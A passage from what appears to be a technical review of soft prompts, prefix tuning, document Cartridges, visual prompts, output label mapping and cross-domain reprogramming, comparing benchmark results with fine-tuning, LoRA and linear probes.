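T5 and the other language models here are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The model compares a token's query with the available keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. In prompt tuning, the frozen model computes the soft prompt's keys and values in every layer, just as it would for words. In prefix tuning, the keys and values at the added positions are themselves trained, in every layer.

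A prefix can thus put the model into internal states that an input embedding might never produce. It also requires more access, because a user who can send only inputs, even raw embeddings, cannot install a prefix. Prefix tuning therefore doesn't strictly work through the input interface.

Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights. In one task, the model had to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The prefix for this task holds about 250,000 numbers. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix and a large network that expanded it, then discarded the network and kept only its output.

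The prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts on a scale of 0 to 100, while fine-tuning scored 68.2. Training only input embeddings, as prompt tuning does, scored 48.1 with one embedding and 62.2 with ten. Twenty embeddings scored 61.9, which was no better than ten and still well below the prefix.

The prefix did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles, scoring 36.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap. But it beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average when there were only 50 to 500 training examples. With so little data, starting the prefix from the activations of real words worked much better than starting from random numbers, even when the words were as irrelevant as "elephant".

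### T5 from Small to XXL

GPT-2 Medium is a small model, and Lester and colleagues suspected that prompt tuning would work better on larger ones. They tried it on five sizes of T5, with roughly 77 million, 250 million, 780 million, 2.8 billion and 11 billion weights. They used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks meant to be harder than GLUE, and trained a separate prompt for each task for 30,000 steps.

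Fine-tuning was clearly better on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At XXL, prompt tuning matched the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines, a model trained on all the tasks together. The XXL prompts averaged 90.5 on the development sets. That score is probably a little high, because Lester and colleagues also used those sets to decide when to stop training each prompt.

Prompt-tuned T5-Large also beat GPT-3, a model more than 220 times its size, when GPT-3 was given only a few worked examples in its input. Much of this advantage may come from the data, because the soft prompts were trained on full training sets, with over 100,000 examples for the largest task.

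Larger models were also less sensitive to the method's settings. Most of the models needed more than one prompt token to do well, and beyond 20 tokens the gains were small. XXL did well with a single token, so 4,096 numbers were enough to specify its task. Initializing the prompt with the embeddings of the class names rather than random numbers helped the smaller models but made no difference at XXL.

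On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training a 100-token prompt for XXL took almost four hours to converge, compared with 21 minutes for a one-token prompt.

Because prompts are small, one can train several for the same task and combine their answers by vote. Using five prompts per task raised the SuperGLUE average from 90.5 to 91.3. The operator stores one copy of the model and runs all five prompts on the same question in a single batch.

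### Why span corruption makes a model hard to steer

These results depended on an extra stage of training. T5 originally learned by span corruption, which replaces stretches of a text with numbered markers and trains the model to supply the missing words. For example, in "The train left the station at noon", one marker might replace "left the" and another might replace "noon". The correct output is then the first marker, "left the", the second marker, "noon", and a closing marker.

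A model trained only in this way has never been trained on natural text without markers, either as input or as output. Its training outputs always start with a marker, but in a new task the output should start with a word such as "true". Fine-tuning easily removes the tendency to start with a marker by changing the weights that produce it. A soft prompt leaves those weights unchanged, so it has to override the tendency through the input.

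Lester and colleagues tested this explanation by first putting a marker at the start of every correct answer, so that the new task looked more like the one T5 was originally trained on. This hardly helped. They then trained T5 to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps, about a tenth as many as in its original training. This helped at every model size, and longer training generally helped more. The extra training is needed only once, and the same frozen model can then be used with any number of prompts.

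Without the extra stage, only the smallest and largest of the five models, Small and XXL, worked well. Base, Large and XL scored zero on many tasks because they never wrote a valid class name, and instead copied pieces of the input or wrote nothing. XXL may have done well because a larger model offers more ways to avoid this behavior, but the experiments do not establish the reason.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

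Lester and colleagues expected frozen weights to help when the test data differ from the training data, because a small prompt can store fewer quirks of the training set. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other question sets. They scored the results with F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Test set | Source of the texts | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
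|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning did better than fine-tuning on four of the six unfamiliar datasets, but its advantage came mostly from TextbookQA. On the other five, it scored 0.1 points lower on average. In a second test, the task was to identify whether two sentences were paraphrases. Prompt tuning was 3.2 points more accurate than fine-tuning when trained on questions from the website Quora and tested on news sentences, but the two methods were about equally accurate when trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions.

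Prefix tuning gives some support to the same idea. When Li and Liang trained on news and tested on sports articles, prefix tuning scored 31.5 on ROUGE-L and fine-tuning scored 30.3. Adapters, which also leave the original weights unchanged, did about as well as prefixes on unfamiliar topics in the table task. Linear probes show a similar advantage over fine-tuning. The benefit therefore probably comes from freezing the model rather than from soft prompts in particular.

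### Trying to read the prompts

Lester and colleagues found the vocabulary tokens nearest to each learned embedding in their T5 prompts. The five nearest tokens were usually related in meaning. One group was "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another included "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random points in the embedding space did not have such neighbours, so the learned embeddings resemble words in some respect.

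However, the prompts made no sense when read in order. In long prompts, several positions often had the same neighbours, which suggests that the prompt had spare capacity or that information was hard to tie to a position. Class names often appeared among the neighbours, even when training had not started from them, so the prompt may well hold a list of permitted answers.

The tokens nearest to the BoolQ prompts included many like "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggested that prompts partly serve to prepare the model for a subject. That is plausible, but nearest tokens are weak evidence of what a prompt does, since Khashabi and colleagues made working prompts resemble the instructions for unrelated tasks.

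### Where soft prompts match fine-tuning

Other researchers soon made the same comparison on different models. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuning, soft prompts at the input, and trained prompts in every layer, a method much like prefix tuning. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, made the comparison on GPT-3. The table shows some of their results alongside the earlier ones from GPT-2. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query that answers a question, and in MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

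| Model and size | Task | Fine-tuning | Input only | Every layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 345 million | restaurant sentences | 68.2 | 62.2 | 69.7 | *Prefix-Tuning* |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | BoolQ | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM, 2 billion | BoolQ | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM, 10 billion | BoolQ | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | Liu and colleagues |
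| RoBERTa, 355 million | SQuAD | 94.6 | 12.0 | 94.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | MNLI | 89.5 | 88.6 | 89.5 | *LoRA* |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | WikiSQL | 73.8 | 63.1 | 70.1 | *LoRA* |

The BoolQ rows show the same effect of size in a second family of models. Below 10 billion weights, a prompt at the input falls well short of fine-tuning, and at 10 billion it catches up. Prompts in every layer come close to fine-tuning even on small models. Liu and colleagues also trained an output layer for this version, but it made little difference on the four classification tasks where they checked. When they put prompts in only some of BERT's layers, the layers near the output worked best. An outsider can reach only the input, which seems to be the least effective place for a given number of trained values.

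With soft prompts, RoBERTa scored only 12.0 on SQuAD, while T5 reached 94.8 with prompt tuning. RoBERTa had to mark the answer by labelling the words of the passage, whereas T5 could write it out. Soft prompts therefore seem to fail here because the model is small and has to label words, not because they are unsuited to question answering in general.

WikiSQL is a more serious problem for the claim that large models close the gap. GPT-3 is sixteen times the size of T5-XXL, but a soft prompt at its input still scored 10.7 points below fine-tuning. LoRA scored 73.4 with 4.7 million trained parameters, close to the soft prompt's 3.2 million. Performance dropped significantly when the prompt was longer than 256 tokens. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" suggests that so many artificial tokens may make the input too unlike the text GPT-3 was trained on. The soft prompt was a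 rival to the paper's own method, so it may have been trained less carefully. But it did nearly as well as fine-tuning on MNLI in the same experiments, so poor training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Writing database queries may require a bigger change in the model's behavior than a prompt can produce.

More generally, the differences between methods seem to shrink as models grow. Su, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, compared prompt tuning, LoRA, adapters, bias tuning and full fine-tuning on up to eleven tasks. From the smallest to the largest T5, the standard deviation of the methods' average scores fell from 2.75 to 1.72 points. They also placed trainable parameters at random positions in the models, and the positions mattered less in larger models. Large models are thus easier to adapt with almost any method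 that trains few parameters, which weakens the case for soft prompts.

### Later comparisons and the training recipe

Prompt tuning did much worse in two broader comparisons. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested fourteen light methods on T5, using three SuperGLUE tasks and one summarisation task. On the version with 3 billion weights, prompt tuning averaged 8.4, compared with 75.5 for LoRA and 74.8 for full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning never did better than giving the same answer every time. As in the span corruption experiments, a score that low usually means the model is not writing valid class names.

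*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 27 datasets. Prompt tuning averaged 50.0, prefix tuning 45.9 and LoRA 80.1. Even BitFit, which trains only 163,840 added bias terms, averaged 75.3, so the small number of trained values in a soft prompt cannot explain its lower score.

The training settings probably explain much of it. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with a learning rate (which sets the size of each step) of 0.3. Lialin and colleagues tried learning rates no higher than 0.001, and their rule of three passes through the data gives fewer than 1,000 steps on each SuperGLUE task. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method. These rates aren't directly comparable because the optimisers differed, but a soft prompt trained with very small steps may hardly move from its starting point. Belanec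 and colleagues thought that prompts would need separate tuning for each dataset.

These comparisons do not refute the result on T5-XXL, but they show that LoRA works with ordinary settings and soft prompts often do not, which is reason enough for most people to choose LoRA. Unlike merged LoRA weights, soft prompts also slow the model down. Lialin and colleagues found that a prompt-tuned T5 processed text at 59 to 65% of the speed of the fully fine-tuned model.

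*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* gives two further reasons for LoRA's popularity. LoRA works in models that do not generate text one token at a time, and it can change the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts. Prompts and prefixes affect those layers only indirectly.

At least one recent result favors soft prompts. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) compared 100-token prompts with LoRA on two small Llama models, using the same number of trainable parameters and trying seven learning rates for each. The prompts improved safety more than LoRA did at every rate, sometimes by more than 20%. However, LoRA may be at a disadvantage with so few trainable parameters.

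*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares a soft prompt with LoRA on finding objects in images from ten examples. The soft prompt scored 14.7 and the best of six LoRA sizes scored 14.2, but the prompt's position was chosen using the test data. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports beating LoRA on three text datasets with a similar number of trained values. It moves the prefix out of the attention calculation, which makes it a rather different method from original prefix tuning.

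### Documents stored as trained prefixes

Prefix tuning is now also used to store documents. As a language model processes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. For a 128,000-token document, the cache of a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes up 84 GB.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced a document's key-value cache with a much smaller one, called a Cartridge, which they trained in advance while keeping the model frozen. They describe this process as essentially equivalent to prefix tuning.

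Their first attempt trained the Cartridge to predict the document's text token by token. It could then reproduce the document perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it made the model bad at answering other questions about the document. The method that worked has two stages. First, the model reads pieces of the document and writes conversations in which it quizzes itself about them. Then the same frozen model goes through each conversation twice, once with the relevant piece c in view and once with only the Cartridge Z. Training adjusts Z to minimise the sum, over all positions t in the conversation s, of

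KL( p(· | c, s before t) ‖ p(· | Z, s before t) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of next-token probabilities is from the first. Suppose the model with the document gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "15" a probability of 0.1, while the model with the Cartridge gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.794. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical. The Cartridge therefore learns from the full set of probabilities at each position as well as from the words.

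On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of having the document in the input while using 38.6 times less memory. At its peak, a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. One document, a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written resources, was too long for the model's input. With a Cartridge of the whole book, the model's translations scored 11.0 points higher on a measure of character overlap than with the first 130,000 tokens in its input. They were only as good as its translations with a well-chosen selection from the book.

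Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing documents with LoRA. The prefix, which usually does worse than LoRA, did better both on questions about the document and on unrelated ones. This may be because a document normally reaches the model as keys and values, so a prefix imitates something the model can already use. Each document needs a separate round of training, which is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about it.

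*Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the training to large collections of documents and reports compression of 10 to 100 times. *Cartridges++* (2026) addresses what its title calls "off-context derailment", a term that suggests a stored document can disrupt the model when the conversation changes topic.

### Soft prompts beside plain instructions

In 2021, plain prompting was a weak alternative to training. GPT-3 with a few examples in its input scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 89.3 for a fine-tuned T5-XXL. Models have since become much better at following instructions, and prompting alone is now often enough.

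Belanec and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain instructions and no further training, and it beat the prompt-tuned version on 21 of the 27 datasets. Both versions received the same instructions, so the badly trained soft prompt usually made the results worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untuned model scored 79.2 and beat all seven trained versions, including LoRA at 69.1.

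Training still improved scores on most of the other tasks. The untrained model averages about 57, against 80.1 for LoRA. Part of that difference may only reflect the form of the answers, because the untrained model scored 0.5 on one paraphrase dataset, far below the score expected of a model that understood the question and answered in the required words. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small and dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a well-trained soft prompt would compare with instructions to a current leading model.

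Instructions are also far easier to use, because anyone can type them, whereas a soft prompt needs software that accepts raw embeddings. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) found soft prompts the hardest of three methods to train and evaluate, partly because vLLM, a common program for running language models, handled embedding inputs differently from model to model.

Soft prompts remain useful when someone controls the model, has labelled data and wants to leave the weights unchanged. *SPADE* (2026) uses them to detect text written by AI. It trains one soft prompt for human text and another for AI text, then measures the log-probability the frozen model assigns to a new text after each prompt. If this is −210 after the AI prompt and −225 after the human one, the difference of 15 counts as evidence that an AI wrote the text. SPADE learns its prompts from examples instead of using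 a typed instruction to ask the model who wrote the text.

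## Visual prompts for image models

Unlike a soft prompt, a learned pattern of pixels needs no special software, because a user can send it through an image model's ordinary input. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of prompt tuning to images. They learned one pattern of pixels for each task and added it to every image, while the model stayed frozen. They described prompting and adversarial reprogramming as the same general idea, which separate communities had developed for different reasons. They wrote that earlier work on reprogramming image models had pursued adversarial goals or had tried only small models and simple datasets.

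### What a visual prompt is

Bahng and colleagues use "visual prompt" for any change to an image's pixels that adapts a model, including learned patterns like theirs.

Visual prompt tuning has a similar name but works inside the model. Jia, Tang and colleagues introduced it in *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022). It is mostly used with vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the patches' embeddings much as a language model processes tokens. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The shallow version adds trained embeddings beside the patch embeddings at the first layer, and the deep version adds new ones at every layer. Both also train an output layer. Because both versions require access to the model's internals, someone who can only send it pictures can't use them.

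People also use "visual prompt" to mean a circle, point or box drawn on an image to direct a model to an object. These marks work without being trained because the model already responds to them, as when a segmentation model outlines the object inside a box.

### A border of 69,840 numbers

Bahng and colleagues enlarged or shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of their models. Their pattern is a border 30 pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel, which gives

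2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 2 × 30) = 180 × 388 = 69,840

trainable values, about a quarter as many as in the square-counting frame of 2018. That frame surrounded a much smaller picture. This border lies on top of the picture's own edges, so it partly obscures them.

For an image x with the correct answer y, training looks for the pattern v that maximises

Pr(y | x + v)

averaged over the training images. As with the 2018 program, only the pattern changes during training. Bahng and colleagues made 1,000 passes through each dataset.

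The output mapping depended on the type of model. For ordinary classifiers, Bahng and colleagues assigned the new classes to old label numbers arbitrarily, as Elsayed and colleagues had done. For CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, they used words instead of label numbers. One part of CLIP turns an image into an embedding, and another turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training brought the embeddings of matching pairs close together.

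CLIP can classify satellite photographs using one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a forest" and "This is a photo of a river". It measures how similar the photograph's embedding is to each sentence's embedding, multiplies the similarities by a fixed number, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. If the similarities are 0.27 and 0.25 and the multiplier is 100, the scores are 27 and 25, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training the border on forest photographs moves the photographs' embeddings closer to that of the forest sentence. The sentences serve as the output mapping, so there is no need to pair forests with an unrelated label.

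### CLIP and ordinary classifiers compared

Bahng and colleagues tried four models on twelve classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training images | Visual prompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| ResNeXt | 3.5 billion from Instagram | 32.4 | 71.7 | 83.2 |
| Big Transfer | 14 million | 32.6 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
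| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 25.7 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

With the sentences alone, CLIP averaged 54.2%, so the visual border added 24 points. Most of this gain came from four datasets. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 88.4% on house numbers (SVHN), where guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. It rose from 20.2% to 81.4% on counting objects in computer-drawn scenes (CLEVR), from 40.0% to 96.4% on satellite images (EuroSAT), and from 42.4% to 84.5% on another set of aerial photographs. On the other eight datasets the average gain was 5.6 points, with small losses on food and pets.

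The visual prompt beat the linear probe by 1.1 points on EuroSAT, 23.0 on SVHN and 15.4 on CLEVR. It did far worse on flowers, scoring 70.3% against the probe's 96.9%. Bahng and colleagues found that the prompt generally helped more when a dataset looked less like ImageNet, which they used as a stand-in for CLIP's unpublished training data. It also helped more when the images in a dataset resembled one another, as one would expect, since a single pattern has to suit them all.

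Adding even one learned pixel, with only three colour values, raised CLIP's accuracy on the EuroSAT images by 3 points. CLIP still misclassified more than half of them. For prompts in a fixed position, accuracy improved with prompt size up to about 70,000 values and then fell, possibly because a wider border covers more of the picture.

Bahng and colleagues, like Lester and colleagues, expected freezing the model to help with unfamiliar data. They tested this on tissue slides from a new hospital, satellite images from new regions and years, and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. CLIP averaged 58.1% with the visual prompt, 62.6% with a linear probe and 61.6% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's lead over the visual prompt was smaller than on the twelve ordinary datasets, but the linear probe's lead hardly changed.

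On the tissue slides, the visual prompt was the most accurate method at 89.8%, compared with 84.9% for the linear probe and 83.3% for fine-tuning. With ResNet-50, however, the prompt was the least accurate on the same slides, and fine-tuning had the best average accuracy on all three ordinary classifiers. The evidence for using visual prompts on unfamiliar data is therefore weak for models other than CLIP.

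### Why swapped labels are hard to overcome

The three ordinary classifiers trailed their linear probes by about 40 points or more. To see whether the arbitrary labels caused this gap, Bahng and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on a small dataset they made of cats and dogs. Accuracy with a trained prompt was 100% when they assigned each animal to a similar ImageNet label, such as "Chihuahua" for dogs, but fell to 62.5% when they swapped the two labels and trained again.

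ResNet-50 calculates each of its 1,000 scores as a fixed weighted sum of its internal features. Features typical of a small dog raise the "Chihuahua" score, and an input pattern cannot change those weights. If the dog and cat labels are swapped, the same pattern has to make images of dogs produce cat features and vice versa. This again depends on nonlinear interactions between the pattern and the picture.

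The frozen network probably distinguished the animals well in both versions. Swapping two entries in the output mapping would have recovered the lost accuracy without any training, whereas training 69,840 values did not. A poor mapping can thus waste what the network has already learned, and several groups tried to choose better ones.

### Matching old labels to new classes

A simple improvement is to run the new images through the frozen classifier before training any prompt, and pair each new class with the label the classifier gives its images most often. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* that these pairs go out of date, because training the prompt changes the classifier's predictions. Their method, iterative label mapping, recalculates the pairs at each pass through the data and then trains the prompt with them. The final pairs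 often make visual sense. For example, the method matched marigolds with "orange" and spear thistles with "cardoon", a similar-looking plant.

In these methods, each old label can serve only one new class. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* that this can keep a class from getting its best match. When they adapted a classifier to CIFAR-10, "moving van" was the best match for "automobile" but had already been assigned to "truck". A one-to-one mapping also uses only one old label for each new class, although a photograph of a dog may raise the scores of several breeds.

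Cai and colleagues replaced the pairs with a table of weights. Apart from a smoothing term and a final rescaling, the weight between an old label s and a new class t is

(images of class t that the model labels s) / (all images that the model labels s)

Suppose the classifier labels 30 training images "moving van", of which 20 are trucks and 10 are automobiles. The label then counts towards "truck" with weight 20/30 and "automobile" with weight 10/30. The score of each new class is the weighted sum of the old scores. A second version also counts the classifier's other likely labels for each image, in proportion to their probabilities.

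The next table shows average accuracy on twelve datasets with ResNet-18, a smaller ImageNet classifier. The first column gives results with the pattern surrounding the picture, and the second gives results with the pattern laid over a picture enlarged to full size.

| Output mapping, with a trained prompt | Pattern around the picture | Pattern over the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 27.2 | – |
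| Most frequent label | 37.2 | – |
| Iterative label mapping | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Weights from the top label | 45.3 | 49.3 |
| Weights from several labels | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| Trained linear layer | 56.3 | 60.8 |

Changing only the output mapping can therefore double the accuracy of a visual prompt. But without any visual prompt, the linear probe that Chen and colleagues trained on ResNet-18 averages 67.9% accuracy on the same twelve datasets.

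### When arbitrary labels are good enough

The figures from Chen and colleagues for individual datasets help reconcile these results with those of 2018. In that earlier work, networks classified handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy or better, even when the pixels were shuffled, using labels such as "tench" to stand for the digits.

| Dataset | Classes | Random pairs | Iterative label mapping |
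|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Pet breeds (OxfordPets) | 37 | 9.3 | 65.4 |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 102 | 11.0 | 27.9 |

Assigning ImageNet labels to classes at random lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on house numbers but by 56 points on pet breeds. The loss was larger on pets because ImageNet has labels for many of the same breeds, such as beagles and boxers. A random mapping discards what the model has learned about those breeds, and the prompt has to counteract it. A handwritten digit has no natural counterpart among the ImageNet labels, so "tench" will do about as well as any other. The number of classes cannot be the main reason for the difference, since these datasets have more kinds of traffic sign than pet breeds, and the loss on traffic signs was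 only 6 points.

The 2018 experiments show that a program can attach new meanings to labels when the network does not strongly associate the images with other labels. The cat-and-dog test shows how hard it is to reverse an association that the network already has. The test used one network, a toy dataset and a smaller pattern than in 2018, so it does not prove that reversal is impossible. The prompt may even have raised accuracy considerably, because accuracy with swapped labels would have started near zero if ResNet-50 could already recognise nearly all of the animals.

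### An output mapping that does most of the work

Training a visual prompt is slow even though the model is frozen, because the gradient has to pass through the whole network at every step. The methods in the ResNet-18 table all made 200 passes through the data. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) asked how much a better output mapping could achieve without this training.

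They left the prompt at its starting value and ran each training image through the model once. For each new class c they recorded the average μ_c of the model's full list of scores and the share π_c of the training images in that class. They also estimated Σ, a matrix that describes how the scores vary together among images of the same class. A new image with scores z then goes to the class with the highest value of

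g_c(z) = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log π_c

This is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. Suppose the model gave only one score, z, which averages 2 for cats and 4 for dogs with a variance of 1 in each class, and the classes are equally common. The last term is then the same for both classes and can be left out, so the value is 2z − 2 for cats and 4z − 8 for dogs. The two are equal at z = 3, halfway between the averages. An image with a score of 3.5 gets 5 for cats and 6 for dogs, so the method classifies it as a dog. With 1,000 scores, Σ gives less weight to differences that also occur within a class. A few hundred images are too few to estimate such a large matrix reliably, so Li and colleagues blend their estimate with a simpler one.

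On ResNet-18 with full-size images, this mapping averaged 69.1% accuracy across twelve datasets with no prompt training. A trained linear layer combined with a trained prompt had reached 60.8%. When Li and colleagues then trained the prompt for up to 20 passes, the average rose to 71.9%, but accuracy changed on only three datasets. It rose from 60.6% to 84.7% on house numbers, from 75.9% to 84.5% on traffic signs, and from 37.8% to 38.6% on car models.

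The gap to the linear probe has thus closed on ResNet-18, at least across results from separate papers, mainly because the output mapping has become a kind of linear probe. ResNet-18's scores are weighted sums of its internal features, so a linear mapping of the scores is also a linear classifier on those features. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, this method needs only the full list of scores, which an outsider may be able to get. A service that returns only the most likely label would not provide enough information.

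### Better prompts for CLIP

On CLIP, better training of the pattern itself made a larger difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level*, shrank each picture to 164 × 164 pixels and put the pattern around it, so that the two no longer overlapped. They also varied the training images, for example by flipping them, and rescaled the gradient at each step. Both of these techniques come from research on adversarial examples. Their prompt averaged 82.5% on twelve datasets, compared with 76.5% for the method of Bahng and colleagues, 80.3% for a linear probe and 88.1% for fine-tuning. (One dataset differs from the original twelve, so these averages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

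Shrinking the picture accounts for only part of the improvement, since the new training techniques alone gave 80.5% with the picture at full size. On the three tests with unfamiliar data, the improved prompt averaged 66.7%, compared with 66.0% for fine-tuning and 63.0% for the linear probe. On ResNet-50, it reached 28.6% with arbitrary labels. Pairing each class with its most frequent label raised this to 41.3%, but the linear probe scored 73.3% on the same datasets.

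For CLIP, improving the output mapping means choosing better sentences. Chen and colleagues used their iterative method to choose one of 81 sentence templates for each class. For the buttercup class, the result was "a close-up photo of a buttercup". Accuracy on flowers rose from 70.0% to 83.7%.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the templates with descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Some describe features common in a class, and others describe features that set it apart from other classes. During training, the method finds the three closest descriptions of each kind for every image and class, and averages their similarities to the image to get the class's score. Two photographs of a globe thistle can therefore match different descriptions, one of which may mention blue-violet petals. The method repeats the search as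 the prompt changes.

Xiao and colleagues describe methods that replace the single pattern with a separate one for each image, generated by a small network. One of these methods, BlackVIP, trains the network using only queries to the image model. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) uses several learned patterns per task, which improves accuracy but requires the model to process each image several times.

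### How much the pattern still adds

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, returned to a single pattern and improved the output mapping again. Their method learns how much weight to give each description of a class. It then corrects each class's score using the scores of all the other classes, since descriptions such as "twin-engine" fit many kinds of aircraft. If f is the list of class scores and E the learned table of corrections, the final scores are

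z = f + fE

E starts at zero, so training begins with CLIP's own judgement and adjusts it.

The table shows results for a CLIP model with 16 training examples per class, averaged over eleven datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain sentences, no training | 61.5 |
| Pattern over the picture | 74.4 |
| Linear probe, trained together with a pattern | 76.3 |
| Pattern around the picture | 76.5 |
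| Pattern around the picture, with descriptions | 78.5 |
| Several patterns, with descriptions | 79.7 |
| Discriminant analysis on descriptions, no trained pattern | 81.2 |
| One pattern, with descriptions and class corrections | 82.7 |

The best method beats the linear probe by 6.4 points, but its trained pixel pattern adds little outside EuroSAT. Removing the pattern lowers the method's average accuracy to 78.0%, and two thirds of that loss comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy drops from 92.7% to 58.5%. On the other ten datasets, the pattern adds 1.7 points on average. Removing the class corrections lowers accuracy about as much as removing the pattern, with the largest losses on cars and aircraft.

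Li and colleagues also proved that once the pattern is fixed, any method that combines CLIP's similarities with fixed weights amounts to a linear classifier on CLIP's image embedding. This includes their own method, and after training they merge its descriptions, weights and corrections into a single matrix. The method's advantage over an ordinary linear probe probably comes from the descriptions, which give the classifier a sensible starting point when there are only 16 training examples.

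The method without a trained pattern is also much faster. On flowers with a smaller CLIP model, it trained in 17 seconds and reached 94.0%, while the method with several patterns took about an hour and reached 80.9%.

Soft prompts for language models improved as the models grew, but visual prompts have not shown the same trend. In tests by Cai and colleagues on the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the plain pattern over the picture averaged 61.1%, below the 68.7% that the model reached with sentences alone. Their pattern with descriptions reached 75.5%, only 2.3 points more than the descriptions without any training, compared with a gain of 9.5 points on the smaller ViT-B/16. The larger model may need different training settings, but so far there is no evidence from these tests that a pattern of pixels is more useful with larger image models. Even the 2026 results come from CLIP and older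 classifiers.

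## Reprogramming image and speech models for medical data and time series

Visual prompts adapt image models to other images, whereas cross-domain reprogramming adapts a model to a different type of data. For example, an image classifier may receive brain measurements, or a speech recogniser may receive heartbeat data. Labelled medical data are scarce and expensive, while photographs and speech recordings are plentiful, so reusing one of the many good image or speech models is appealing.

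In *Model Reprogramming*, Chen (2022) sets no limit on how different the original and new data may be, but requires that the new data have no more input dimensions than the original data and that the new task have no more classes than the original task.

The first condition exists because the new data have to fit inside the model's input. A heartbeat of 140 readings fits into a one-second sound recording of 16,000 values with plenty of room for a program, but a series of 20,000 readings does not fit. The second exists because the output mapping gives each new class at least one old label of its own, so a model with two labels cannot cover five classes. Chen's general reason is that reprogramming suits a move from a complex domain to a simpler one, and the reverse may not work. Neither condition is absolute, since people can shrink their data if they accept losing some detail, and a trained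 output layer can have any number of outputs.

### Detecting autism with an ImageNet classifier

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, used the 2018 attack to learn from scarce data. They kept Elsayed and colleagues' program, including the tanh and the mask, and applied it to three medical tasks.

The most unusual task was to tell from a functional MRI scan, which records brain activity over time, whether a person has autism. The data came from 503 people with autism and 531 without. For each person, a 200 × 200 grid shows how strongly activity in each pair of brain regions is correlated. Tsai and colleagues put this grid in the middle of a 299 × 299 picture, in all three colour channels, and let the program fill the border, which has 148,203 trainable values.

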